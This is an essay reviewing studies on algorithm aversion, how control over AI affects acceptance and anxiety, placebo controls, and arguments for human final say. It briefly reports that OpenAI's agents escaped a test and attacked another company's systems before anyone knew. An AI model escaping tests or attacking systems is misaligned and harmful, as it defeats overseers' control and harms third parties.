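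Suppose a bank lets its loan officers adjust each applicant's credit score by up to two points out of 100. The officers may become much happier to work with the model because they feel more in control, but their actual control will be slight, and nearly every applicant will get the same answer as before. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend that managers who want staff to use an algorithm let them make limited adjustments, which makes sense if the algorithm is better than the staff. A company could use the same method to win acceptance for a mediocre model, although the researchers caution that people may refuse to use a model with much larger errors than the one they studied.

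### Does the effect last once people see mistakes?

In those experiments, people chose the model before they had used it. Algorithm aversion is strongest after people see an algorithm fail, so Dietvorst and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 818 people and two rounds of 10 estimates. The researchers assigned the method for the first round. Some participants had to accept the model's estimates unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. The researchers then told participants how large the errors had been and let them choose a method for the second round.

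People who could make adjustments in the first round were more satisfied with the process than people who couldn't, but they were not significantly more confident that it had worked well. People limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely.

In the second round, more than 80% of participants used the model in some way, even though they had learned about its errors. Surprisingly, people who had been able to adjust the model were more likely to give up control altogether, with 30% choosing to use its estimates unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had never been able to adjust it. The experienced Claude Code users who let the agent work without approving each action may have had a similar experience, since they can still interrupt it.

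The gap between 30% and 12% has another possible explanation. People who had to accept the model's estimates made none of their own in the first round, so they never learned how inaccurate their own would have been. Some may then have relied on their own judgement because they had seen no reason to doubt it.

### Control compared with an explanation

The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about how the model worked. If they had understood it, they might have accepted it without needing to change anything. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* by repeating the experiment with a different task and showing some people the model's logic. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results.

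The 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using the time of day, type of day, weather, temperature, humidity and wind. Rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 an hour and averaged 190. Participants learned that a machine-learning model could make the same predictions with an average error of 80 bikes. They could earn up to £5 for accuracy.

Bohlen and colleagues gave three groups of participants different amounts of control over the model's predictions. The first group could either use the predictions unchanged or do without them. The second could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes if they chose to use the model. The third saw every prediction and could change it by any amount. The researchers also showed about half of each group graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's predictions.

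Being able to adjust the model's predictions made people clearly more likely to choose it. Of those who could adjust them, 73.9% chose the model (65 of 88), compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't (47 of 92). Seeing the graphs made no significant difference: 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model (62 of 97), compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (50 of 83). These figures leave out the people who could change predictions freely, because they didn't have to choose.

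The table shows how far participants' predictions were from the true number of rentals, on average.

| What people could do with the model's predictions | Error with graphs | Error without graphs | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take them or leave them | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Adjust them by up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Change them freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |
| All participants | 108.8 | 115.9 | 112.3 |

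People who could make adjustments had significantly smaller errors than those who couldn't, but the difference between limited and free adjustment could easily be due to chance. As in the earlier experiments, they did better mainly because they relied on the model more. Every average error in the table is still larger than the model's, which was about 80 bikes.

People who saw the graphs had smaller errors in every row, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to be conclusive. To have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they saw, they would have needed 1,289 participants, and about 2,000 for a simple comparison of people with and without graphs.

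The same caution applies to people's choice of the model. Calculated roughly from the numbers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the graphs runs from about 10 percentage points fewer people choosing the model to 18 points more. For the option to adjust, it runs from 9 to 37 points more. The ranges overlap, so although control very probably helps, the experiment doesn't prove that it helps more than an explanation.

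The explanation was also weak. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone had studied them. The graphs described the model's general behaviour but not how it reached a particular prediction. Most people already know that fewer cyclists go out in the rain, so a graph of this probably taught them little. A clinician deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar diagnosis might gain much more from an explanation.

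### Control over how the system works

People can also influence an algorithm before it makes any predictions. In another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), Cheng and Chouldechova distinguish outcome control, a say in how people use a model's predictions, from process control, a say in how developers build the model. Loan officers have outcome control if they can adjust a credit score, and process control if they help decide which facts about applicants the model considers.

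Cheng and Chouldechova repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control and tested two kinds of process control with participants from two online platforms. People were more willing to use the model if they could choose the type of algorithm that developers trained. Choosing the input factors didn't make them more willing, which is odd because most people know more about whether income should count towards a loan than about types of algorithm. People with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than those with only one.

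These results fit the idea that people want some control but don't much mind how much. But the researchers only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control, and they stress how hard it is to reproduce them. Bohlen and colleagues clearly replicated the effect two years later, so it is probably real, though its size may depend on the task and the participants.

*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which 116 people played a cooperative game with an AI, delivering dishes and earning a bonus for each one. Everyone played with three versions of the same AI. They could change the behaviour settings of one version while it worked, another had fixed settings, and a third had hidden ones. When people chose a partner, most picked the one they could control, and this preference held after the researchers accounted for people's scores with each partner. People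 also rated the controllable partner as more predictable and more effective.

### When somebody else checks the AI

Most people who encounter AI at work can't rebuild it or change its settings, but they may hear that a colleague has checked its output. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, compared this kind of reassurance with direct control. They asked 181 people to imagine leading a team and to rate how well three applicants fitted a job. After each rating, participants saw a recommendation presented as an AI system's but written in advance by the researchers, and could then revise their rating.

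They measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their own rating towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

For example, if a team leader gives an applicant 40, the AI recommends 80 and she settles on 50, she has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's rating, so the weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its rating.

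| What participants could do or believed | Average weight of advice | p-value against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation (comparison group) | 0.06 | |
| They could set the AI's priorities | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| A colleague had used the AI to make the recommendation | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendation | 0.33 | 0.011 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, so they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0125, instead of the usual 0.05. Only a colleague's verification significantly increased people's use of the advice.

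The averages for verification and direct control were close, at 0.33 and 0.30, and direct control didn't differ significantly from the two kinds of third-party involvement taken together. These results don't establish that verification works and direct control doesn't. The paper also reports 181 participants, but its main test implies 187. The difference could matter because one result falls just inside the significance threshold and another just outside it.

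The priorities participants set did not change the AI's recommendations. Participants may have noticed this, which could have weakened the effect of setting them. Everyone, including the comparison group, could also ignore the AI. Participants who had only this final say almost completely disregarded the advice, so the final say alone didn't make people rely on it. This doesn't contradict the forecasting experiments, because people there who chose the model with limited adjustments gave up the right to ignore it.

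The applicants in this experiment were fictional, so it could not measure what applicants thought. A real applicant might be glad that an experienced manager had verified the AI's rating, but less glad to learn that the verification made the team leader more likely to follow the rating.

### Giving up the final say for a better result

People may want control over a decision only if keeping it doesn't mean a worse result. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked people whether they would rather have an algorithm or a human expert make a decision for them. Each option either gave participants the final say or didn't, and had a better or worse expected result. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

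In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income for an expected return of either 3% or 21%. Some had the final say, so they would receive advice and could approve or refuse the investment. For the others, the money would leave their account automatically. In a second experiment, 210 people invested a real £1 that the researchers had given them. In a third, another 210 imagined using a dating service that found suitable partners with either 75% or 95% accuracy.

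The table shows the average preference for the algorithm depending on what it offered.

| Experiment | With the final say | Without the final say | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 3.99 | 3.49 | 4.97 | 2.57 |
| Real investment of £1 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 5.11 | 3.07 |
| Imagined dating service | 4.36 | 2.66 | 4.19 | 2.89 |

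Expected profit mattered far more than who had the final say in both investment experiments. In dating, who had the final say mattered slightly more than accuracy. The dating result resembles the survey finding that people most want to keep AI out of personal matters such as love and faith.

However, the three experiments weren't equally hard tests of people's wish for control. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, while a matchmaker with 95% accuracy is only about a quarter more accurate than one with 75%. The size of the reward may therefore explain part of the contrast between money and love. Few people would worry much about losing control of £1 they had just received, but someone investing a pension might feel differently.

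Control can also matter more than whether the decision-maker is human. In the dating experiment, people strongly preferred the algorithm when they could overrule it but not the human (average 5.55). They strongly preferred the human when they could overrule the human but not the algorithm (2.22). When both offered the same amount of control, people leaned only slightly towards the human (3.1). People who say they want a human to choose their date may mostly want to choose for themselves.

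Schaap and colleagues found no significant preference for the human in either investment experiment, and they argue that researchers should stop describing algorithm aversion as a general phenomenon. They say earlier experimenters often told participants less about the algorithm than about the human, or told them about the algorithm's errors. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. If people aren't generally averse to algorithms, they value the option to adjust one for its own sake rather than as a remedy for prejudice, and some will give it up for a high enough return.

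### People on the receiving end

A loan applicant is in a different position from all these participants because she can't adjust the model's output and often can't choose who decides. When a bank tells her that a human can change the decision, it may mean that she can challenge it, or only that an officer may choose to overrule the model.

In nine well-known early experiments, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because people thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. The researchers tried to reduce the aversion, for example by limiting the machine to advising a human. Some of their remedies helped, but they concluded that the aversion was hard to remove completely. Most participants judged the decisions as outsiders rather than as the patient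 or defendant.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were reluctant to use medical care from AI, mainly because they feared it would overlook what was unique about them. This reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. Pezzo and Beckstead replied that patients do prefer AI to a human provider as long as the AI is better. Both can be right if patients treat a doctor's involvement as a sign of good care when they know little about the AI's accuracy.

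Later research suggests that a doctor's involvement may not be enough. Zysk and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reis and others in which people rated medical advice from a doctor using AI about the same as advice from AI alone. They rated both as less reliable and less empathetic than advice from a doctor working without AI, and were less willing to follow either. Zysk and colleagues also cite a study in which customers reacted better when human control over the AI was clearly visible. Patients may suspect that a doctor who uses AI is only passing on its answer, so it could matter whether they can see the doctor making up her own mind.

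In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the fairness of automated loan decisions. People thought the process was fairer when applicants could contest the result, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made it seem fairer. An appeal lets applicants act for themselves, whereas oversight gives power to a bank employee they never meet, who may or may not use it on their behalf.

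Still, people do care who makes an assessment. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged algorithmic risk assessments less favourably than human ones that were equally accurate and equally biased against particular groups. Putting an official's name on a decision could therefore make it more acceptable without making it any better for the person it concerns. This may also explain why oversight had no detectable effect on people's views of automated loans. If the algorithm still makes the decision, applicants may regard it as the algorithm's even when a person oversees it.

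The evidence that people accept AI decisions more readily when they can change them themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so when only someone else can. The hiring experiment is a partial exception, but the colleague in it had already checked each recommendation, which is much more than a bank promises when it says only that its officers *may* review refusals.

### Accepting AI without fearing it less

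The experiments on forecasting, hiring and investing measured what people chose, how far they followed advice or how satisfied they were, but not how afraid they were. Satisfaction, measured in Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, comes closest, though someone can be dissatisfied with a model that predicts maths scores without being afraid of it.

Most of these tasks gave participants little to fear. A participant who refused to commit to the bike model risked losing part of a £5 bonus, and no decision about her own life depended on the model. She may have refused because she trusted her own judgement, or because she was annoyed at having to accept 20 predictions unseen. The option to adjust the predictions could have won her over without calming any fear.

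People also accept decisions for reasons unrelated to how they feel about AI. A woman who needs a mortgage may agree to an automated assessment because every bank in town uses one. If a right of appeal persuades her to apply, she may be just as worried as before, but a researcher who counts applications will record greater acceptance.

People could also fear an AI less without using it more. A radiologist who can overrule an AI may stop worrying that it will force her into a mistake, but still ignore its advice because she thinks she reads scans better. Control over one decision may also leave a person's greatest fear unchanged. A warehouse worker who can change the schedule that software gives him may use the software every day and still expect the next version to replace him.

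## Does a sense of control lower anxiety about AI?

People who feel able to cope with the changes AI brings tend to see it as less of a threat. But the link is weak, and most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can't show whether a sense of control lowers anxiety or less anxious people feel more in control.

### How researchers measure AI anxiety

Many researchers use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2022. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so total scores can range from 21 to 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* gives the number of statements in each of the scale's four parts. The three quoted examples in the table appear in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*.

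| Part of the scale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Fear that an AI product may get out of control and malfunction |
| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" |

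The third part takes its name from *AI Anxiety*, an essay by Johnson and Verdicchio. They accept that there are good reasons to be anxious about AI, but they blame much of the fear on confusion, including a habit of looking only at the AI program and forgetting the humans around it. The name therefore implies that people who agree with these statements are missing something. But OpenAI's agents escaped a test in 2026, so someone who fears that AI could get out of control may just be reacting to that news.

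### Does the scale measure fear of losing control?

Only one of the scale's 21 statements is about AI getting out of control, though another, about AI making robots autonomous, comes close. Someone who gives these two statements a 7 and the rest a 1 will score 33 out of 147, while someone who gives a 7 only to the eight statements about learning about AI will score 69. A researcher who looks only at the totals will conclude that the second person is far more anxious, and will miss the first person's intense fear of losing control.

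Reporting the four parts separately helps a little. But the sociotechnical part covers both misuse and autonomous AI, and Quinnipiac's pollsters got very different results for these two dangers when they made people choose between them. Some shortened versions mix the two even more. *Is employment anxiety among vocal music students associated with AI replacement concerns?*, for example, used a single statement to cover loss of control, malfunction and misuse.

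The scale also fits poorly with some definitions of what it measures. Karakış and Erdil (2026), in *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI*, define AI anxiety as fear and unease about a perceived loss of control over AI systems, but divide it into the scale's four parts. A student who gets nervous reading a software manual counts as anxious on the scale, though that nervousness hardly fits the definition. Karakış and Erdil also cite research on trainee teachers in which women were more anxious than men about learning, jobs and AI configuration, but not about the sociotechnical items, which suggests that those items measure a somewhat different fear from the rest.

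*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, treats "loss-of-control anxiety" as a separate type of anxiety about AI. The review includes worries about privacy, biased decisions and a lack of transparency in this type, and argues that all of them involve losing predictability and a sense of control. This argument draws on general research into anxiety, so it is a plausible hypothesis about AI that still needs testing.

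### What the survey of Chinese students found

Liang and Du tested a more detailed model of how a sense of control might matter. In this model, students thinking about AI judge whether they can cope with the changes it brings (perceived controllability) and whether their efforts to adapt will bring results. Five traits and circumstances influence these two judgements, and all seven factors can influence how threatening AI seems.

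The researchers estimated the strength of each link with a path coefficient. The coefficient from perceived controllability to perceived threat was −0.135. This means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived controllability scored 0.135 standard deviations lower on perceived threat, if the model's other predictors stayed the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) That is a difference of about a fifth of a point on the seven-point threat scale.

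Multiplying a factor's effect on controllability by controllability's effect on threat gives an estimate of the factor's indirect effect on threat. For AI anxiety, this is −0.145 × −0.135, or about 0.02. The table gives the results for all five factors.

| Factor | Path to perceived controllability | Effect on threat through controllability | Total effect on threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good experiences with AI systems | 0.329 | −0.045 | −0.218 |
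| Belief that ability grows with effort | 0.240 | −0.033 | −0.092 |
| Confidence in using AI | 0.177 | −0.024 | −0.190 |
| AI anxiety | −0.145 | 0.020 | 0.147 |
| Having too much to do | −0.280 | 0.038 | 0.494 |

All five indirect effects were statistically significant, which is why Liang and Du describe controllability as a general mechanism, but the effects were small. Controllability accounted for only about a seventh of the total effect of anxiety and less than a tenth of the effect of having too much to do.

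Whether effort would pay off mattered more than controllability. Its path coefficient to perceived threat was 0.341, about two and a half times as strong as controllability's. The full model explained 42.9% of the variation in perceived threat, compared with 41.9% when controllability was left out. A final-year history student may feel able to learn to use AI and still doubt that anyone will hire her for it.

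### Why the survey can't show that control calms people

The students' sense of control, as Liang and Du measured it, had little to do with controlling an AI. Eight of the ten statements on controllability came from a general scale of how much people feel held back by outside constraints, and they added two to suit the context. A student with wealthy parents and good grades could easily score high without having any say over the software that will screen her job applications.

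The survey's outcome was also perceived threat, not anxiety. The model treats anxiety as one of the causes of low controllability. If giving people control made them calmer, the influence would run in the opposite direction. The data fit both directions equally well, because the students answered all the questions at one time and a correlation is the same whichever factor comes first. Anxiety and low controllability may even make each other worse.

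The relationship was weak, whatever its direction. Before adjusting for other factors, Liang and Du estimated the strength of the association between anxiety and controllability at about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so differences in one account for about 3% of the differences in the other.

A general tendency to be anxious could also produce the whole association. In a survey of 242 people, *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) found a correlation of 0.45 between scores on Wang and Wang's AI anxiety scale and a measure of how people feel before any event that makes them anxious, such as being under a lot of pressure. People who are anxious about most things may be anxious about AI and also feel that life is beyond their control, without either feeling causing the other.

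When Liang and Du controlled for gender, year of study, subject and type of university, the path from controllability to threat weakened from −0.135 to −0.115. They had no measure of general anxiety, so they couldn't control for it. They recruited the students through teachers, student groups and social networks, and 96% were in their third or fourth year, when worries about jobs are probably at their worst.

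The researchers recommend that universities give students more practice with AI to strengthen their sense of control. This may well be good advice, but their survey didn't test it.

### People who feel in control of their lives

In psychology, locus of control is a person's general belief about what determines the course of her life. People with an internal locus think that it depends mostly on their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute more of it to fate, chance or other people. If a general sense of control reduced fear of AI, people with an internal locus should be less afraid.

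Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, found no sign that a sense of control lowers fear of AI among 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. They measured fear with a four-item questionnaire that is closer to measuring concern about loss of control than Wang and Wang's scale. One item, for example, covers fear of robots that can make their own decisions and act on them. The correlation between internal locus and fear was 0.04, and the researchers still found no significant direct link after adjusting for factors such as country and gender (p = 0.242). People with an external locus were slightly more afraid (a correlation of 0.11), but that link was no longer significant after adjustment.

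The measures of control were poor. Each consisted of two statements, such as "I'm my own boss" for internal locus and "Fate often gets in the way of my plans" for external locus. Their reliability, which shows how consistently the statements measure the same thing, was 0.62 for internal locus and only 0.45 for external, where 1 would be perfect. Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are, and a standard formula corrects for this:

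corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

The fear questionnaire had a reliability of 0.77. The corrected correlation is 0.04 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.77), or about 0.06, for internal locus and about 0.19 for external locus. So unless the measurement errors were unusual, they can't explain the lack of a strong correlation between fear and an internal locus.

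Feeling in control may also have effects on fear of AI that cancel out. In Kerbage and colleagues' data, people with an internal locus of control were slightly less likely to freeze in uncertain situations, but they worried more about preparing for what was coming. People who believe their future depends on their own choices have a reason to worry about those choices. Both freezing and worrying were associated with more fear of AI. These indirect links were tiny, though, and the survey can't show what caused what.

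Lack of control can even be comforting. Kerbage and colleagues cite research in Muslim populations in which people who believed more strongly in fate had a more external locus of control, meaning they were more inclined to see outside forces as determining what happens to them. But this belief could also bring serenity when facing uncertainty. Perhaps people can bear having little control if they trust whoever or whatever has it. Most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies, so most of them probably won't find such comfort in AI.

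Mays and colleagues, who surveyed 2,254 Americans in early 2019, did find that locus of control was associated with how comfortable people were with AI in various roles, as were fear of robots and confidence with technology. But comfort with an AI colleague or boss isn't the same as a lack of anxiety about AI in general. The two surveys also differ in country, age group and date. Kerbage and colleagues' participants were 21 on average and answered in July 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. Any of these differences could explain why only one survey found a link.

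### Does using AI make people calmer?

In *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It*, people who used AI a moderate amount were less anxious than those who used it either a little or heavily. Practice could give people a sense of control by teaching them what an AI will and won't do, but that would not explain why heavy users were more anxious than moderate users.

The researchers suggest that moderate use makes AI familiar, while heavy use raises new concerns about dependency, control and ethics. Their data don't support the part about dependency. Heavy users did depend on AI more, but people who depended on it more were no more anxious (correlation of −0.02). The researchers didn't measure perceived control, so the part about control is a guess.

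Anxiety could also affect how much people use AI. A translator anxious about losing her job to AI may use it all day to keep up with her competitors, while another may be so anxious that she refuses to use it. People like these would produce both ends of the U even if using AI had no effect on anyone's anxiety.

The U shape needs confirmation. AI use explained 8.6% of the differences in anxiety among these participants, recruited online in October 2024. People unfamiliar with AI skipped the main questions, so the study provides little evidence about non-users. The published standard errors also don't match their p-values, so any calculation of how much use is too much would be unreliable.

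### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether control lowers anxiety, researchers need to give some people control over an AI, withhold it from others and compare how anxious they are. Earlier experiments did only part of this. Glass and Singer's stop button controlled noise rather than an AI, the people who watched disobedient robots had no control over them, and the studies of adjustable forecasts didn't measure fear. Liang and Du also call for new experiments, but on training and experience with AI rather than on control.

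A better test would vary actual control and perceived control separately. Suppose 1,600 people apply for a real grant of £100 and an AI scores their applications. The researchers could divide them at random into four groups of 400:

| What applicants hear | A person will reconsider complaints | Nobody will reconsider complaints |
|---|---|---|
| "You can appeal to a person" | They have control and know it | They only feel in control |
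| Nothing about appeals | They have control but don't know it | They have no control and don't feel any |

With groups this large, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups. They would tell everyone the same overall odds of getting a grant, so that people wouldn't think an appeal improved their chance of getting £100.

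The timing of the questions would matter. While applicants are waiting for a result, nobody has appealed, so any difference between the groups must come from what they believe. If belief is enough to calm people, both groups that heard about appeals should be equally relaxed. A week after the refusals, some applicants will have appealed to a person who listened and others to an inbox that nobody reads. Those whose appeals went unread could easily end up more anxious than people who never heard about appeals.

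A fifth group could receive a full explanation of how the AI scores applications, but no appeal. If they were as calm as the people who could appeal, predictability would matter as much as control. The researchers should also ask all participants how anxious they are about AI in general, because being able to appeal one grant decision may not reassure someone who fears that AI will take her job or escape human control.

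In this experiment, the researchers would deceive one group. An ethics committee might allow this when £100 is involved and the researchers explain the deception afterwards, but a bank that sent a similar letter would have no plan to explain it.

### When control is only a feeling

People readily feel in control of things they can't influence. The psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) called this the illusion of control, meaning that people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and some picked their own ticket while others were given one. Picking a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win, but those who had picked their own later wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, compared with $1.96 for the others.

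Some of the people who picked their own tickets may just have dreaded selling one that went on to win. But if they did feel luckier, a bank could probably create a similar feeling by letting applicants choose between two identical credit models.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found something similar with software. They showed people their social media feeds in a system with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with settings, whether the settings worked or had no systematic effect. The researchers compared these settings to placebos.

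When the feed didn't do what users expected, they often blamed themselves, even when the settings were random. A control that doesn't work can therefore shift responsibility onto its user. Someone who carefully sets her "AI preferences" in a recruitment app and then hears from no employers may conclude that she chose the wrong ones.

A feeling of control can also make people less careful. In three experiments, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) varied how much control people had over the release of personal information. Those with more control were more willing to disclose sensitive details, even when that control did nothing to reduce the risk that strangers would see and use them. People seemed to focus on whether they could decide what to publish, and to neglect what others could do with it afterwards, which they couldn't control.

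An AI chatbot with a prominent button for deleting conversations might have the same effect. A user who sees it may share health details she would otherwise have kept private. If the company has already trained its next model on the conversation, deleting her copy won't undo that.

None of these experiments measured anxiety about AI. Satisfaction, high asking prices and willingness to disclose are at most indirect signs that people felt calmer. Still, the results make it likely that a company could reassure customers without giving them any control, and that some customers would be worse off as a result.

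### When is it right to reassure people?

Anxiety is unpleasant, so relieving it has value even if nothing else changes. Someone who lies awake worrying about a superintelligence she can't influence gains nothing from the worry. A therapist can help her sleep without telling her anything false about AI. Kerbage and colleagues suggest exploring this kind of help, including accurate information about the technology and ways to reduce stress.

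The simplest way to reassure people honestly is to tell them about control they already have. An applicant refused by her bank may feel better when she learns that it must reconsider her case on request, and she can then make that request. The stop button in Glass and Singer's experiments is a similar case if it really worked, since telling people about a real power is honest even if they never need to use it.

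Giving people even a very small amount of control can be honest if they know its limits, as they did in the forecasting experiments. A bank that lets its officers change credit scores by two points doesn't mislead them if it tells them about the limit, but it would mislead its customers if it advertised that "our officers make the final decision".

Misleading reassurance becomes harmful when someone relies on it to make a choice. Suppose a bank's refusal letter says that a person checked every refusal, when an employee only clicked "confirm" on a list of 300 names. An applicant who believes the letter may think an appeal is pointless and miss the deadline, losing the actual control that an appeal gave her. A useful test is whether she would have acted differently if she had known how the check worked.

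A defender of placebo controls could reply that many of them pass this test. If a fake slider makes someone enjoy her music recommendations more, she seems to lose nothing by not knowing that it has no effect. But the slider also gives the company a reason not to find out whether users would like one that works, and a user who trusts it in a music app may trust a similar one in an app that handles her insurance claim.

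Some anxiety is also useful. Karakış and Erdil cite research in which moderate AI anxiety was associated with more innovative behaviour at work, perhaps because it pushed employees to adapt, while too much anxiety undermined their optimism. A student who is right to think that AI is changing her profession may need retraining more than reassurance.

The same goes for politics. The Foundation for American Innovation called its findings *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. A government could respond to that wish with a law that gives people more control, or with an advertising campaign that only makes them feel more in control. If the campaign worked, fewer people might ask for the law.

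A claim about very capable AI can mislead people even if it is literally true. A company may well be right when it assures the public that it can shut down its agents at any time. But when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI didn't know at first that there was anything to shut down.

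## Why should a human have the final say?

Most people want a human to make serious decisions about them, but that doesn't prove they are right. A common justification is that humans notice mistakes that machines miss, including disastrous ones. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology improves. If a bank's model made fewer mistakes than its loan officers, anyone relying on this justification would have to let the model decide.

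Philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for reasons that don't depend on humans being more accurate. The main ones concern responsibility, respect, individual justice, legitimacy and safety.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility starts with how learning machines behave:

1. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do.
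2. People aren't responsible for what they couldn't have predicted.
3. So when a learning machine wrongs someone, perhaps nobody is responsible.
4. Somebody should always be responsible for a serious decision about a person.
5. So a human should make such decisions.

The first three steps come from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. The last two steps suggest that society could instead keep the machine but have a human decide.

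Suppose a bank's model starts refusing loans to nurses who work nights, because their overtime makes their pay irregular. Nobody programmed it to do this. The developer didn't foresee it, the manager never heard about it, and no loan officer saw the applications. If an officer had decided each case, a refused nurse would at least know who to blame.

But the bank chose to use a model it couldn't fully predict, and that choice may be enough to make it responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. The bank can also compensate the nurses whether or not anyone foresaw the problem.

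A defender of Matthias could reply that paying compensation isn't the same as deserving blame. If the bank tested its model carefully and no reasonable test would have found the fault, it seems unfair to blame anyone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the worry that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

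This reply also weakens the case for a human decision. An officer who relies on the model's score may be no better than the model's developer at predicting when it will be wrong. The officer's signature lets the nurse name someone in a complaint, but it doesn't make the officer responsible for a fault she couldn't have found. The argument therefore supports having someone who understands the model and answers for its use. It supports having an officer decide every case only if she can make up her own mind.

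### Judgment by someone who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own argument on equality between citizens. They call it role-reversibility, meaning that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. With the related idea that a judge should be able to understand a person's reasons, the argument goes like this:

1. A person facing a serious judgment is entitled to a judge who can grasp her reasons and could one day be in her position.
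2. An AI can't be in her position, because it can't go to prison or lose its home, and it may not be able to grasp her reasons as another person would.
3. So she is entitled to a human judge.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that twelve neighbours could one day try her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't claim that juries began for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's main features and is one of the best reasons to keep juries. They would accept robots as judges once robots are also defendants.

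Solove and Matsumi (2024) support the point about grasping reasons, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and perhaps never will be.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters only because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, a human judge who could never be a defendant might become careless about sending people to prison. If something else made an AI judge careful, such as good design and regular checks, defendants might not need it to be vulnerable too. Role-reversibility could then be essential for human judges but not for AI judges.

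Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reply in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy is an end AI can't achieve. They argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversibility makes it easier, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A programmer could tell a sentencing system to let off one first offender in ten, but that would be a lottery. If the system let off everyone who met certain conditions, that would be a more lenient rule.

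The legal scholar Aziz Huq, a critic of these arguments, writes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that mercy is a poor basis for a right because judges grant it at their discretion and nobody is entitled to it. But a defendant with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who is capable of it, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket has no right to the prize but does have a right to a draw she could win.

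Huq's objection about dignity is harder to answer. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a person may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Respecting these people might mean letting them choose between a human and a machine.

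The argument from respect is most convincing for criminal punishment, where mercy has an obvious place. It is weaker for loans because few people think a bank owes them mercy, even though a loan officer may well need a mortgage herself one day.

### The case that no rule foresaw

Another argument for human judgment is that general rules don't fit unusual people:

1. Justice requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases.
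2. A machine-learning model works by generalising from earlier cases.
3. So justice requires human judgment.

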